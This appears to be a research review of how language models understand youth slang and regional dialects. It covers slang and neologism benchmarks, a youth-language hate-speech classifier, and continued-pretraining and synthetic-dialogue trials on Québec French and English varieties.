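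Seven models were given texts with the slang removed and had to fill the gap. Three were BERT and similar models, and four were small chat models with one to seven billion weights. Only exact matches counted, and the models averaged 2%. The chat models averaged 4% when the prompt specified that the answer was Australian or Indian slang. With four options to choose from, they were right 49% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

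The table gives the chat models' results on the scenes that Gemini wrote, without the hint about slang.

| Model | Produced the term, Australian | Produced the term, Indian | Chose the term, Australian | Chose the term, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0, 1B | 0.1% | 0.4% | 35.5% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 39.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 58.9% | 80.0% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 1.9% | 3.3% | 39.4% | 40.8% |

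The low scores for producing a term understate what the models know. When the missing term was "maggot bag", Australian slang for a meat pie, OLMo wrote "pie", which shows that it understood the scene. The prompt asked only for the best-fitting answer.

The scores for choosing a term probably overstate how well the models understand slang. The three wrong options were slang terms drawn at random, so some did not fit the sentence grammatically. For "I just got bitten by a ___", the options were "mossie" (a mosquito), "gonski", "ripping" and "munted". Someone who has never heard any of these words can still rule out the last two.

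Native speakers sorted 120 of OLMo's worst answers by type of error. The largest group, 38 answers, made no sense in context, such as "34" for "amber fluid" (beer). Half of these were responses to Australian sentences from Urban Dictionary. The other 82 answers showed some understanding of the scene or its tone, which supports Dilsiz and colleagues' view that the models often lack the regional wording more than the idea behind it.

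The failures can't be explained by the terms being new, since people in Indian cities have used one of the Indian terms, "prepone" (to move an event to an earlier time), since at least the 1950s. However, the models were small and ran in compressed form on a single Apple computer, so their scores are weak evidence of how the largest chatbots would perform.

Models also generate slang that differs from people's. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared 58,197 slang usages generated by GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. The dictionary entries were divided fairly evenly between newly coined words and old words with new senses, but both models coined new words far more often than they reused old ones. Giving the models a meaning from the dictionary and asking for a term to express it reduced this bias but did not remove it.

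The human definitions were also often about sex, money and other people, while GPT-4o's leaned towards words like "energy", "excitement" and "playful", perhaps because its later training steers it away from offensive topics. A developer who used generated slang to make up for a shortage of youth text would therefore add cheerful new compounds and little of the slang people actually use.

### Gen Alpha expressions

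*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) is the most direct test of children's slang. Mehta, who belongs to Generation Alpha (people born from 2010 to 2024), was at a middle school in California. She and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions from games, social media and video platforms. One is "let him cook", which can praise someone who is doing well or mock someone who is about to fail.

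They tested 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional content moderators and four models. The tasks were to explain each expression, say how its meaning varies between platforms, and identify possible harm. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Children aged 11–14 | Parents | Moderators | Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic meaning | 98.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
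| Context | 96.0 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 52.3 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| Safety | 92.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 42.3 | 38.4 | 36.2 | 32.5 |

The models did about as well as the adults, and three of the four did better than the moderators on context. A platform that replaced its adult moderators with one of these models would lose little understanding of children's slang, mainly because the adults understood little of it.

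The children's lead is probably smaller than it looks. A group of 24 children aged 11 to 14 had helped to establish how people used the expressions, and Mehta and Giunchiglia marked the models' answers against interpretations that Generation Alpha had approved. If the same 24 children took the test, which seems likely because the numbers match, they had helped set the standard for their own answers.

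The children and the models also had different tasks. The children saw platform screenshots and judged safety from hypothetical interactions, whereas the printed prompts for the models contain only the expression. Nobody can tell from the words "let him cook" alone whether one player is mocking another. A low safety score therefore means that a model described a phrase's risks badly, but it doesn't show that the model would miss bullying in a real conversation.

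Mehta and Giunchiglia report 23% more false positives for variants of expressions common among minority youth. But they prompted for explanations, not for a decision to remove a post, so it is unclear what they counted as a false positive.

Companies have since replaced all four models. *The Slang Gap* (Montes Delijorge, 2026) describes a newer study in which Alice, a company that sells safety services to AI developers, tested three free chatbots. The chatbots responded well to obvious distress but struggled when slang disguised the risk. All three mistook a coded prompt about child exploitation for a harmless question about gaming or cryptocurrency. Alice has a commercial interest in finding such failures, and language coded to hide its meaning is harder to interpret than ordinary slang.

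### A dataset from one Discord chat room

In the closest thing to a trial of youth text, researchers fine-tuned a hate speech classifier. The work began with a dataset from *Hateful Messages* (Fillies, Peikert and Paschke, 2023), which contains 88,395 messages written between March 2021 and June 2022 in a chat room on Discord, a group chat platform. Five annotators sorted the messages into nine categories, seven of them types of hate speech. About 6.4% of the messages were hateful.

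That percentage does not describe young people's chats in general, because Fillies and colleagues deliberately chose a room with a lot of abuse. They looked for servers with problematic-sounding names, then searched for rooms with many derogatory words.

The researchers acknowledge that the messages are only partly youth language. About 30 of the 249 users gave an age. Only nine were 14 to 17, while 19 were 18 to 25 and four were older. Together they wrote 40% of the messages. One user of unknown age wrote 33,372 messages, which is 38% of the total, and 44% of the hateful ones. Without that person, the share of hateful messages falls from 6.4% to 5.8%. A classifier trained on this chat room could learn that one user's habits rather than how young people in general write.

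Fillies and colleagues also scored how strongly each word signals hate. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs in one class of messages than in the whole dataset:

HS(w) = PMI(w, hateful) − PMI(w, not hateful)

The word's overall frequency cancels out in the subtraction, which leaves a simple comparison:

HS(w) = log [ P(w | hateful messages) / P(w | other messages) ]

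The abbreviation "kys", for "kill yourself", scores 7.4. If the researchers used base-2 logarithms, it is about 170 times as common in hateful messages as in the others. It is the only recent invention among the five highest-scoring words. The other four are slurs and insults long familiar to adults, so a detector may catch much of this room's abuse even if it doesn't recognize youth slang.

### Fine-tuning a detector for new slurs

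Fillies and Paschke (2025), in *Youth language and emerging slurs*, studied the words that existing detectors are most likely to miss. Most of these detectors are versions of BERT fine-tuned on labelled posts. BERT has a fixed vocabulary and splits any other word into pieces. According to *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025), that vocabulary comes from general text and is poorly suited to new slurs, internet jargon and disguised swear words. If BERT splits "rizz" into two or three pieces that also occur in unrelated words, it has to learn the word's meaning from the fine-tuning examples, which may not include it.

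Fillies and Paschke developed a technique for finding emerging hate terms in youth language. They built three test sets, one for these emerging terms, one for established hate terms, and one for overfitting (learning the training examples too literally). Using their Youth Language Bias Score, they compared three detectors from research and one commercial product, and found that adolescent language affected how well the detectors worked. They then fine-tuned a new classifier and tested it in the same way. They describe it as the first hate speech classifier trained specifically for young people's language online.

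An invented example shows why one test set would not be enough. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 hateful messages that contain established slurs, but only 55 of 100 that contain new ones. After fine-tuning, it catches 90 of each, which closes the gap. But the detector may have learned to flag every message that contains a new slur. It would then also remove a post in which a teenager asks what the word means, or complains that a classmate used it. A developer who tested only hateful messages would not notice these errors.

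The design suits a narrow problem. Fillies and Paschke say the study covers only slurs in hateful speech, and much of the harm in Mehta and Giunchiglia's collection involves no slur. For example, "Is it acoustic" puns on "autistic" and mocks someone while looking like an innocent question, so a better slur detector would not catch it. A list of new slurs also doesn't show who is speaking, which matters for words that members of a group have reclaimed.

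The trial is also weak evidence about general models. A classifier only has to output a label, so it can learn that a new word is an insult without learning how teenagers joke, argue or ask for help. Success in fine-tuning a detector on labelled examples would therefore not predict success in adding youth chat to pretraining. It would show that a developer can correct a known gap with a modest amount of chosen data, as long as someone has already identified the words.

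### Abuse that adults overlook

Labelled data also depends on who labels it. The five people who labelled the Discord messages were 21 to 58 years old, averaging 29. Four were native speakers of German and one of Albanian, although the chat was in English. They discussed messages they were unsure about, but they would not have discussed a message that seemed harmless to all of them.

In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues study language that young people find toxic and adults do not. They argue that research on detecting toxicity has ignored it. Adult annotators will label such language harmless, so a classifier trained on their labels learns to let it through. Adding more youth chat with adult labels would reinforce this error.

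Mehta and Giunchiglia's results make this plausible, since parents identified 35% of the possible harms and the children 92%. Adults could also make the opposite error by reading hostility into a phrase that teenagers use affectionately. A platform could use teenagers' judgements as labels, but it would have to show abusive messages to minors, and teenagers may disagree with one another as much as adults do.

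### Why slang dates

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so they cannot contain words coined later. The model also learns little about words coined shortly before then, because it learns from repetition and a word that is a few months old has appeared in very little text.

Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) measured this with Korean in *KoAGE*. They collected 4,271 new words from news, chats, video comments and other sources, and estimated the year each first appeared. They then asked 21 models to define words from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Where a developer had not published a cutoff, they used the model's release month. A second model judged each answer, and the table shows the percentage of definitions it marked fully correct.

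| Model (training cutoff) | Word alone, before cutoff | Word alone, after cutoff | With one example sentence, before cutoff | With one example sentence, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (October 2023) | 22.1 | 7.1 | 45.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 (September 2024) | 51.2 | 21.2 | 70.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (January 2025) | 64.9 | 25.8 | 71.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (January 2026) | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
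| GPT-5.6 sol (February 2026) | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Average of 13 commercial models | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Average of 8 open-weight models | 11.1 | 1.1 | 31.4 | 15.3 |

When they saw only the word, all five named models scored less than half as well on words from after their cutoff as on earlier words. With an example sentence, their scores fell by only about 30–40%. The word-only scores do not drop to zero, presumably because many new Korean words combine familiar parts from which a model can sometimes work out the meaning. Some of the dates are also wrong, though they fell within a year of lexicographers' dates for 90% of the words that Kim and colleagues could check.

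The training cutoff is only part of the problem, since the commercial models failed to define about two thirds of the words that already existed when their training ended. In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with 1,785 words from Korean newspapers, nearly all from 2020 to 2024. Nine models, most released between 2024 and 2026, averaged only about 30 to 50 points out of 100 on most tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the words' rarity also matters. Newer models will therefore not necessarily understand slang that stays within a small group, because it remains rare in the training text however old it is.

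Both collections contain many words that are not youth slang, such as terms from the COVID-19 pandemic. Kim and colleagues also left out old words with new meanings, because it is hard to say when a new meaning became established. Wu and Sun's comparison suggests that this excludes about half of human slang, possibly the half that is harder for models. For example, if a corpus contains "cook" 10,000 times in the kitchen sense and 20 times in the slang sense, nearly all the model's evidence supports the wrong reading when someone uses the slang sense.

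Slang also changes meaning. According to Mehta and Giunchiglia, "sigma" began as a personality type, became praise for gaming skill and then turned into an insult in some communities. A model whose training ended before the last change would interpret the insult as a compliment.

Continued pretraining on recent chat can bring a model up to date, but only to the date of the newest text, so the developer would have to repeat it for as long as people use the model. A fine-tuned slur detector also goes out of date. A developer could measure how quickly by fine-tuning a detector on slurs recorded up to a certain year and testing it on slurs that first appeared the year after.

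### Looking words up instead

Another option is to give the model information about a word when it comes up, without changing its weights. The example sentences in Kim and colleagues' test are a simple version of this. For words newer than a commercial model's training text, one example sentence raised the share of correct definitions from 11.1% to 31.2% on average. That is a large gain, but more than two thirds of the definitions were still not fully correct.

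A rough understanding may be enough for many purposes. When models had to choose which of four words fitted a sentence, they were right 85.9% of the time even on words they could not define. As with the Australian slang, choosing is the easier test, but here the wrong options included a new word formed in the same way as the right one and a near-synonym that clashed with the context.

The right definition should help a model more than an example. In *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), models received a Reddit post, a slang term and its definition from a glossary, and decided whether the post used the term in that sense. In a second version, they received the glossary for the whole forum and had to find every slang term. The researchers concluded that the models mainly had difficulty handling long inputs while following instructions about the answer's format, rather than telling the senses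 apart. A lookup system would probably work better if it supplied one relevant entry at a time.

*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) reports a similar benefit for queer slang. On 1,024 sentences from online posts, models defined terms better when given the surrounding sentence and a prompt that mentioned slang. They still did worse than people, and some otherwise correct definitions missed cultural nuances.

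Early slang software relied on dictionaries, which Wu and Sun point out need constant updating. Part of this work can now be automated. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that finds candidate words in dated text, discards those that older sources already contain, and has language models check the rest. A human annotator accepted 95.5% of a sample of 200 Korean words that had passed. When the team adapted the program to English, it found 210 new words in Reddit comments and 160 in online news. But it looks for new forms, so it would miss existing words that gain a new meaning, such as "cook".

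The lookup has the same weakness. A program can easily flag "skibidi" as unfamiliar and search for it, but nothing obvious would trigger a search for "cook" or the letter "L", which players use for "loss" and as a taunt. Checking every word of every message would catch these, but the extra processing may be acceptable for a chatbot and not for a platform that scans millions of posts.

A dictionary entry also doesn't show which of two current meanings a writer intended. An entry for "let him cook" would list both praise and mockery, and the model would have to choose between them using the tone and the rest of the conversation. Training on a lot of real youth chat might teach it to do so, but a definition alone probably would not. Retraining therefore seems more useful for tone and for familiar words with new senses, and lookup for words that are new in form. A developer could test this by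 training one copy of a model further on a year of recent youth chat, giving another copy a dictionary from the same year, and comparing the two on conversations from the year after.

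## Québec French: forum talk against literature as added text

No published trial appears to have compared adding youth chat with adding the same amount of another kind of text. The closest comparison concerns a dialect, Québec French, and in it forum posts did worse than old books.

Québec French has many sayings of its own, such as "Attache ta tuque avec de la broche", which literally means "fasten your woolly hat with wire" and tells people to brace themselves. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, asked 111 models to choose the right definition from ten options, both for Québec expressions and for expressions from the standard French of France. Seventy-three models did significantly better on the standard expressions, and only ten did significantly better on the Québec ones. Almost all of those ten scored below 20% on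 the Québec expressions. Models tuned specially for French were not among the best, probably because their French text came mostly from France or from machine translation.

### Thirty million tokens for every model

Most trials of added text compare a model before and after training on whatever text the researchers could find, so the kind of text and the amount change together. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, separated the two by fixing the amount at 30 million tokens in nearly every run. They continued the pretraining of nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights: CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, three Llama models from Meta and five Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used LoRA with the same settings each time and averaged the results of three runs.

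The text came from a corpus of 86.7 million tokens. The formal part has 52.5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles about Québec (31.2 million), books from a free online library (15.4 million) and the newspaper *Le Soleil* (5.9 million). The informal part has 34.2 million tokens from the forum Dépotoir (22.8 million), comments on Facebook, YouTube and Reddit (6.4 million), a forum for car enthusiasts (4.2 million) and transcribed interviews (the rest).

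Khan and colleagues paired each Québec test with a standard French test of the same skill. The main pair uses Beauchemin and colleagues' 4,633 Québec expressions and 4,938 standard ones. If extra training only made a model better at multiple-choice questions, both scores should rise. All scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. Random guessing among ten options gives about 10.

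### Informal text alone

The table shows each model's score on Québec expressions before the extra training, and how that score changed after training on only formal or only informal text. The last column gives the change in score on standard French expressions after training on informal text.

| Model | Québec, before | Québec, formal text | Québec, informal text | Standard, informal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
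| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5 | +8.2 | +0.7 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.2 | +1.5 | −3.4 | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.5 | +0.6 | −4.0 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9 | +1.4 | −4.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.7 | +1.4 | −4.3 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | +0.1 | −6.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7 | +1.5 | −3.8 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.1 | −2.2 | −7.8 | +6.5 |

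Informal text lowered understanding of Québec expressions in eight of the nine models, and the average score across all nine fell by 4.0 points. Scores on standard French expressions rose in every model, by 5.0 points on average. A developer who trained a model on Québec forum posts and then tested it only in standard French would conclude that the training had worked.

Khan and colleagues do not explain why Québec posts improved performance in standard French. People on today's forums may use many expressions that are also used in France, and few of the regional ones in the test.

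The case for formal text is weaker than the case against informal text, because it depends largely on one model, CroissantLLM. Formal text raised scores on Québec expressions by 1.2 points on average, but by only 0.4 points without CroissantLLM. On a test of this size, a score near 33 has a sampling margin of about 1.4 points either way, so most of the other gains are hard to distinguish from no change.

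Khan and colleagues conclude that extra training helps models that have learned little of the dialect, and that stronger models have already learned most of what the corpus could teach them. Qwen2.5 14B without extra training scored higher than every model with it. The researchers concede that their LoRA settings change a model only slightly and may understate what larger models could gain. But training on informal text with the same settings lowered the largest model's score by 7.8 points.

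Scores on the Québec grammar test changed by at most 2.0 points, which Khan and colleagues take as a sign that the training left the models' grammar intact. In the test, a model chooses which of two sentences is correct according to official Québec guidance, and common regional errors and phrases modelled on English count as wrong. A stable score therefore shows that a model still recognises approved grammar, but not whether it understands the grammar people use on a forum.

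### Mixing formal and informal text

Khan and colleagues trained CroissantLLM on several mixtures to see how the balance matters. They chose it because it had gained the most of the nine models, which also makes it the least typical. The table includes its results on a standard French reading test and its perplexity on Québec text held back from training.

| Added text | Québec expressions | Standard French reading | Perplexity, Québec text |
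|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 56.2 | 17.24 |
| Formal only | 35.7 | 37.7 | 15.63 |
| 75% formal | 33.9 | 40.2 | 15.79 |
| Half and half | 33.7 | 40.8 | 15.99 |
| 25% formal | 32.2 | 41.7 | 16.30 |
| Informal only | 28.2 | 38.9 | 23.19 |
| Half and half, 60 million tokens | 33.8 | 43.5 | 15.67 |

The score on Québec expressions falls steadily as informal text replaces formal text, with the largest drop at the last step. A mixture with 25% formal text, including only 2.2 million tokens of books, still produced more than half of the full gain. A developer with a large forum archive might therefore get much of the benefit by adding a modest amount of formal text.

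Doubling the half-and-half mixture to 60 million tokens raised the score by 0.1 points, while 30 million tokens of formal text alone raised it by 2.0. Khan and colleagues conclude that the mix of text matters more than the amount at this scale. If the sources kept their proportions, the doubled mixture contained about 8.8 million tokens of books, the same as the formal-only run, yet it scored 1.9 points lower. The additional forum posts seem to have cancelled part of what the model learned from the books.

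This result comes from only one doubling of one mixture on one model. Khan and colleagues had 52.5 million tokens of formal text but tested no more than 30 million, so volume might matter more when the text is of a useful kind.

The mix of text also matters when developers train a model from scratch. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted English web pages by register and trained a separate model with 1.71 billion weights on each kind, for 100 billion tokens. Models trained on descriptions, instructions or opinion pieces did well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, while those trained on forum discussions, speech or news did noticeably worse. Unsorted web text beat every register on its own, and combining the best registers brought major further improvements. None of the tests covered slang or dialect, and forum text was unlikely to teach the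 skills they did measure.

### Taking out one source at a time

Khan and colleagues then trained CroissantLLM on the whole mixed corpus and on versions with one kind of text removed. They kept every run at 30 million tokens by using more of the remaining kinds.

| Text removed | Québec expressions | Perplexity, Québec text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 15.91 |
| Literature | 28.3 | 10.46 |
| Wikipedia | 33.8 | 16.32 |
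| News | 34.8 | 15.85 |
| Forums and social media | 34.9 | 15.65 |
| Speech and YouTube comments | 33.7 | 15.89 |

Removing literature lowered the score almost to CroissantLLM's original 27.5. Removing Wikipedia, which is also formal and twice as large, did not change the score. The benefit of formal text in the mixtures therefore came from the literature, not from formality itself.

Removing forums and social media raised the score by 1.2 points, but this does not prove that the posts were harmful. Their removal would also raise literature's share of the training text from about 18% to 28%, which could account for the gain. Removing Wikipedia would raise literature to the same 28% while leaving forums and social media as more than half of the text, and in that run the score stayed about the same. The two runs together are better evidence of harm than either alone, though the 1.1-point gap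 between them is small and comes from one model.

### When perplexity points the wrong way

The run without literature had the best perplexity of any CroissantLLM run but the lowest Québec expressions score in the table. Khan and colleagues attribute the better perplexity to a simpler held-out text, which implies that the text used to measure perplexity, like the training text, had no literature.

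Suppose, for example, that a model averages 3 bits per token on the easy half of a held-out text and 5 bits on the other half, which is difficult prose. The overall average is 4 bits, which is a perplexity of 16. If the researchers drop the difficult half, the average falls to 3 bits and the perplexity to 8, even though the model has not changed.

Removing literature may not fully explain the drop in perplexity from 15.91 to 10.46, because literature is only 18% of the corpus. For its removal alone to explain the drop, the books would need to average about 6.8 bits per token, a perplexity of around 110, which seems too high for published prose. Separate perplexities for each source would help settle this, but Khan and colleagues do not report them.

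Perplexity can also be a poor measure of what a developer cares about, even when the held-out text stays the same. Suppose regional expressions account for one token in a thousand, and training lowers the average loss on them from 10 bits to 5. The average loss over all tokens falls by 0.005 bits, which lowers a perplexity of 16 by about 0.06. Predicting punctuation or common words slightly better could easily have a larger effect.

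Perplexity has some use as a guide. Across the five 30-million-token mixtures in the sweep, it ranked the runs in the same order as the expressions test. But other researchers have also found mismatches between perplexity and task results. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that mixing some English text into further training on Basque made no difference to perplexity but was critical for task results. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), extra training on Bashkir, a Turkic language, raised the perplexity of Mistral 7B by 1.15 points but also improved its classification score by 4.0. Perplexity fell for two other models.

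The same caution applies to the queer slang trial, which used a fall in bits per byte as evidence that the model had learned the slang.

### The cost in standard French

Every run in the sweep lowered CroissantLLM's score on a reading test in standard French, from 56.2 to between 37.7 and 43.5. The test gives a passage and a yes-or-no question about it. Khan and colleagues call this a serious loss hidden by average scores. With formal text only, the reading score fell 18.5 points, but the average of the four general French tests fell less than two, because scores rose for judging film reviews and recognising paraphrases.

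The test has only 178 questions, so chance could move a score by about seven points either way. The fall is larger than that and appears in every run, so it is probably real, but its meaning is less clear. Half of the correct answers are "yes" and half "no", so random guessing would score about 50, and CroissantLLM was not far above that before the extra training.

A model that answered "yes" to every question would get half of them right, but its macro-F1 would be only 33, the average of an F1 of 67 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Scores of 38 to 44 therefore suggest that the trained models leaned heavily towards one answer. This would be a problem for users, but it is different from losing the ability to read French. Khan and colleagues do not report how often the models gave each answer.

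Replacing some of the Québec text with standard French, a technique known as replay, reversed much of the fall. For the half-and-half mixture, 10% replay raised the reading score from 40.8 to 45.8, and 50% replay raised it to 50.1, roughly the level of guessing. The score for understanding Québec expressions stayed between 33 and 34 throughout, but the score on the film reviews fell by 7.7 points. A mixture of French and English worked as well for reading as French alone, which suggests that the gain came from general text more than from standard French in particular.

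The reading score also fell for all three models in an earlier trial with the same corpus. In *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) trained the models on the full corpus for three passes and then six. The chat version of CroissantLLM fell from 50.8 to 32.1, close to what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. The researchers attributed the drop to the corpus, which contains no collection of questions and answers.

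The Basque trial supports this explanation. Without English text, the model lost much of its ability to handle multiple-choice questions within the first few training steps, even though it went on learning to predict Basque. The location of such losses in the network may also matter. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B further on five language families, then moved groups of layers back towards their original weights. Reading comprehension recovered most when they restored the middle layers. The effect on translation varied with the language family and the direction of translation, so developers have no single setting to copy.

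### Old expressions and one forum

The expressions test may favour books because Beauchemin and colleagues took its expressions mainly from two printed dictionaries of Québec expressions and proverbs. They warn that the collection may contain too many "folksy, archaic" items. The books in the training corpus date from 1800 to 1960. The library that supplied them also offers Fréchette's *Originaux et détraqués*, a collection of comic portraits with a preface from 1892. A literary history quoted at the front calls its style "truffé de canadianismes", or full of Canadian expressions. Khan and colleagues do not list the titles they used, so this book may not be among them.

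They suggest much the same explanation, hypothesizing that older literature is the most likely place to find the traditional expressions in the test. They could check by counting how many of the 4,633 expressions occur in each source. If the books contain many and the forums few, the test result would show only that models learn the expressions in their training text, not that literature teaches a dialect better than conversation does. A test built from current Québec slang might reverse the ranking.

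Dépotoir supplied 20.0 of the 30 million tokens in the informal-only run, so a single forum's topics and habits dominate the result. Khan and colleagues removed all the forums and social media together and never removed Dépotoir alone. YouTube comments, which the 2025 trial describes as more youthful in style, made up only 1.9 million tokens, or about 6%, so the result is weak evidence for or against youth text.

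How researchers score the test can matter as much as the training text. Khan and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers, adjusted for length. In the 2025 trial, scores on the same Québec expressions ran from 1.8 to 8.9, all below random guessing. A model that always picked the same option would score about 1.8, so the smallest models probably did little more than that. The improvements in that trial are therefore not good evidence of better understanding.

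The scores are also uncertain because an OpenAI model wrote the wrong definitions, while people wrote the right ones. Beauchemin and colleagues warn that a model might learn to spot machine-written text instead of knowing the expression. Extra training on human prose could change the probability a model assigns to each style, and so change its score for reasons unrelated to Québec French.

Larger commercial models may not need such training for these expressions. In Beauchemin and colleagues' tests, commercial models averaged 83% on them, while open models averaged 35% even after the researchers excluded the worst open models. Some of that lead could come from commercial models having memorised the websites that supplied part of the test. Khan and colleagues tested only understanding, so their results do not show whether the models would write more like people in Québec.

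### Training without any dialect text

Some dialects have too little written text for a developer to choose between books and forums. In August 2026, Srivastava and Chiang tested whether more text in the standard variety could help instead (*Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*). They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on ordinary web pages in German, Italian and Arabic. They left the text unchanged in one version and altered some of it in four others, for example by adding, dropping or swapping letters in some words, or by imitating differences in pronunciation.

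They tested the models on nine combinations of language and task. The tasks included working out what a user wants from a voice assistant and finding names in a text. For each task, they kept the language model fixed and trained a small classifier on its internal representations, using only examples in the standard variety. They then tested the classifier on dialects such as Bavarian, Neapolitan and Egyptian Arabic.

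Extra training improved the average dialect score in 43 of 45 comparisons, by 3.0 points on average. Scores on the standard varieties also rose slightly, by 0.8 points, though Standard German got worse at labelling the details in a request. Both the extra standard text and the random letter changes helped, most clearly in the German voice-assistant task, where accuracy on dialects rose from 61.1% to 65.4% after training on unchanged text and to 71.2% after training on text with letter changes. Across all nine tasks, unchanged text raised dialect scores by about 2.8 points and text with letter changes raised them by about 4.3. More than half of the benefit therefore seems to come from extra practice in the language, which Llama 2 had seen much less of than English.

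The South Tyrolean sentence "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah" is a request to set an alarm for ten in the morning. The original model classified it as a restaurant booking, while the model trained with letter changes classified it correctly. Most of the words are respelled versions of standard German ones, so a model that can handle odd spelling can interpret them. Training on random misspellings would not teach a model idioms, such as the Québec French expression in which fastening a hat with wire means getting ready for trouble.

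Better text prediction was again a poor guide to performance on dialect tasks. With letter changes, improvement on these tasks was unrelated to how much better the model predicted text (a correlation of 0.01), but closely related to how similar its internal representations of a standard sentence and its dialect version had become (0.81).

A smaller check on Qwen2 7B, with one run per condition, gave mixed results. Letter changes raised the German voice-assistant score from 61.9% to 70.3%, but extra training on ordinary text lowered the score for finding names in Egyptian Arabic from 66.4 to 53.6. Qwen2 had been trained on much more multilingual text than Llama 2, so it had less to gain. The tests measure what a classifier can extract from a model's representations, and a chatbot with the same representations might still answer a dialect speaker badly.

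## Fine-tuning on dialect text, generated and real

Srivastava and Chiang altered standard text without using any real dialect writing. A developer short of dialect text can also have a language model write some, which costs far less than collecting it from speakers. In *DialectLLM* (2026), Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues fine-tuned two models on machine-written conversations in national varieties of English. Researchers at York University in Canada and elsewhere instead used real tweets in African American English (AAE), and compared fine-tuning with remedies that leave a model's weights unchanged.

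### How the machine-written dialogues came about

Oh and colleagues covered American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English, but not African American English. They built the dialogues in five steps.

1. They collected differences between Standard American English (SAE) and each other variety. The grammar came from eWAVE, a linguistic atlas of 235 features. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 searched the web for differences in vocabulary and spelling, and a Claude model checked what they found.
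2. Native speakers, many of them linguists, rated each difference from 1 (never used) to 4 (required). The rating set how often the program would apply it: never, 30%, 60% or always. "Ring" for "call" got a 3 in British English, because British people use both.
3. Language models wrote conversations in SAE between a user and an assistant. Each one grew from a word that differs between varieties.
4. A language model rewrote each conversation in the other varieties, starting with vocabulary and spelling. It then applied the grammar rules one at a time, because models tend to slip back into standard grammar.
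5. A final pass compared the changes in vocabulary and spelling with the ratings, undid doubtful ones and added some that the model had missed.

The result was about 400,000 dialogues of one, two, four or eight turns, in three versions. One changes only vocabulary and spelling. Another also adds grammar that users might write, and the third adds only the grammar that suits a chatbot's replies. In the Irish dialogues, a "linen closet" becomes a "hot press".

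The raters thought that a chatbot should not copy some of the atlas's grammatical features, up to 90% of them depending on the variety. A separate group of native speakers compared replies that copied users' grammar with more restrained replies, and preferred the restrained ones in 81% of pairs and the others in 4%. This fits the earlier experiments in which AAE speakers disliked chatbots that imitated them.

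Native speakers of six varieties also compared the dialogues with those from an earlier generator and preferred the new ones about 99% of the time. The earlier generator was easy to beat, since its Australian English included "goodest bet". Oh and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare their dialogues with real conversations, so the result does not show how natural the dialogues are.

### Accuracy of 30%, then 90%

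Oh and colleagues used two tests, one of whether models could name the variety of a dialogue from nine options and one of whether they could choose the reply that suited the user's variety. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on about 365,000 examples in the same format as the tests. The table gives accuracy on one-turn dialogues, averaged over the three versions.

| Model | Naming the variety, before | Naming the variety, after | Choosing the reply, before | Choosing the reply, after |
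|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 34.0% | 92.8% | 31.9% | 96.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.2% | 93.6% | 36.7% | 97.1% |

Oh and colleagues summarize the gain as a rise from 30% to about 90%, which put the fine-tuned models ahead of much larger ones such as Claude Opus 4.1. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B did no better than guessing. Many short dialogues are valid in several varieties, so random guessing would name an acceptable one 31% of the time, and always answering "British" would succeed 37% of the time.

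The gain also came from relatively little text. When Qwen3 8B trained on 1.2% of the examples, it chose the right reply in 47% of one-turn dialogues. With 10% (roughly 36,000 examples), it reached 93%. Oh and colleagues take the gradual rise as a sign that the model was learning dialect patterns rather than memorising examples. They also used separate sets of starting words for the training and test conversations.

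That precaution separates the topics of the training and test dialogues, but the same program produced both, using the same list of spellings, words and grammatical features. Suppose the program puts "ye" into most Irish dialogues, while Irish people write it in one message out of 20. A model trained on the program's output could learn that a message without "ye" is probably not Irish. It would then do very well on more dialogues from the same program and badly on real Irish messages.

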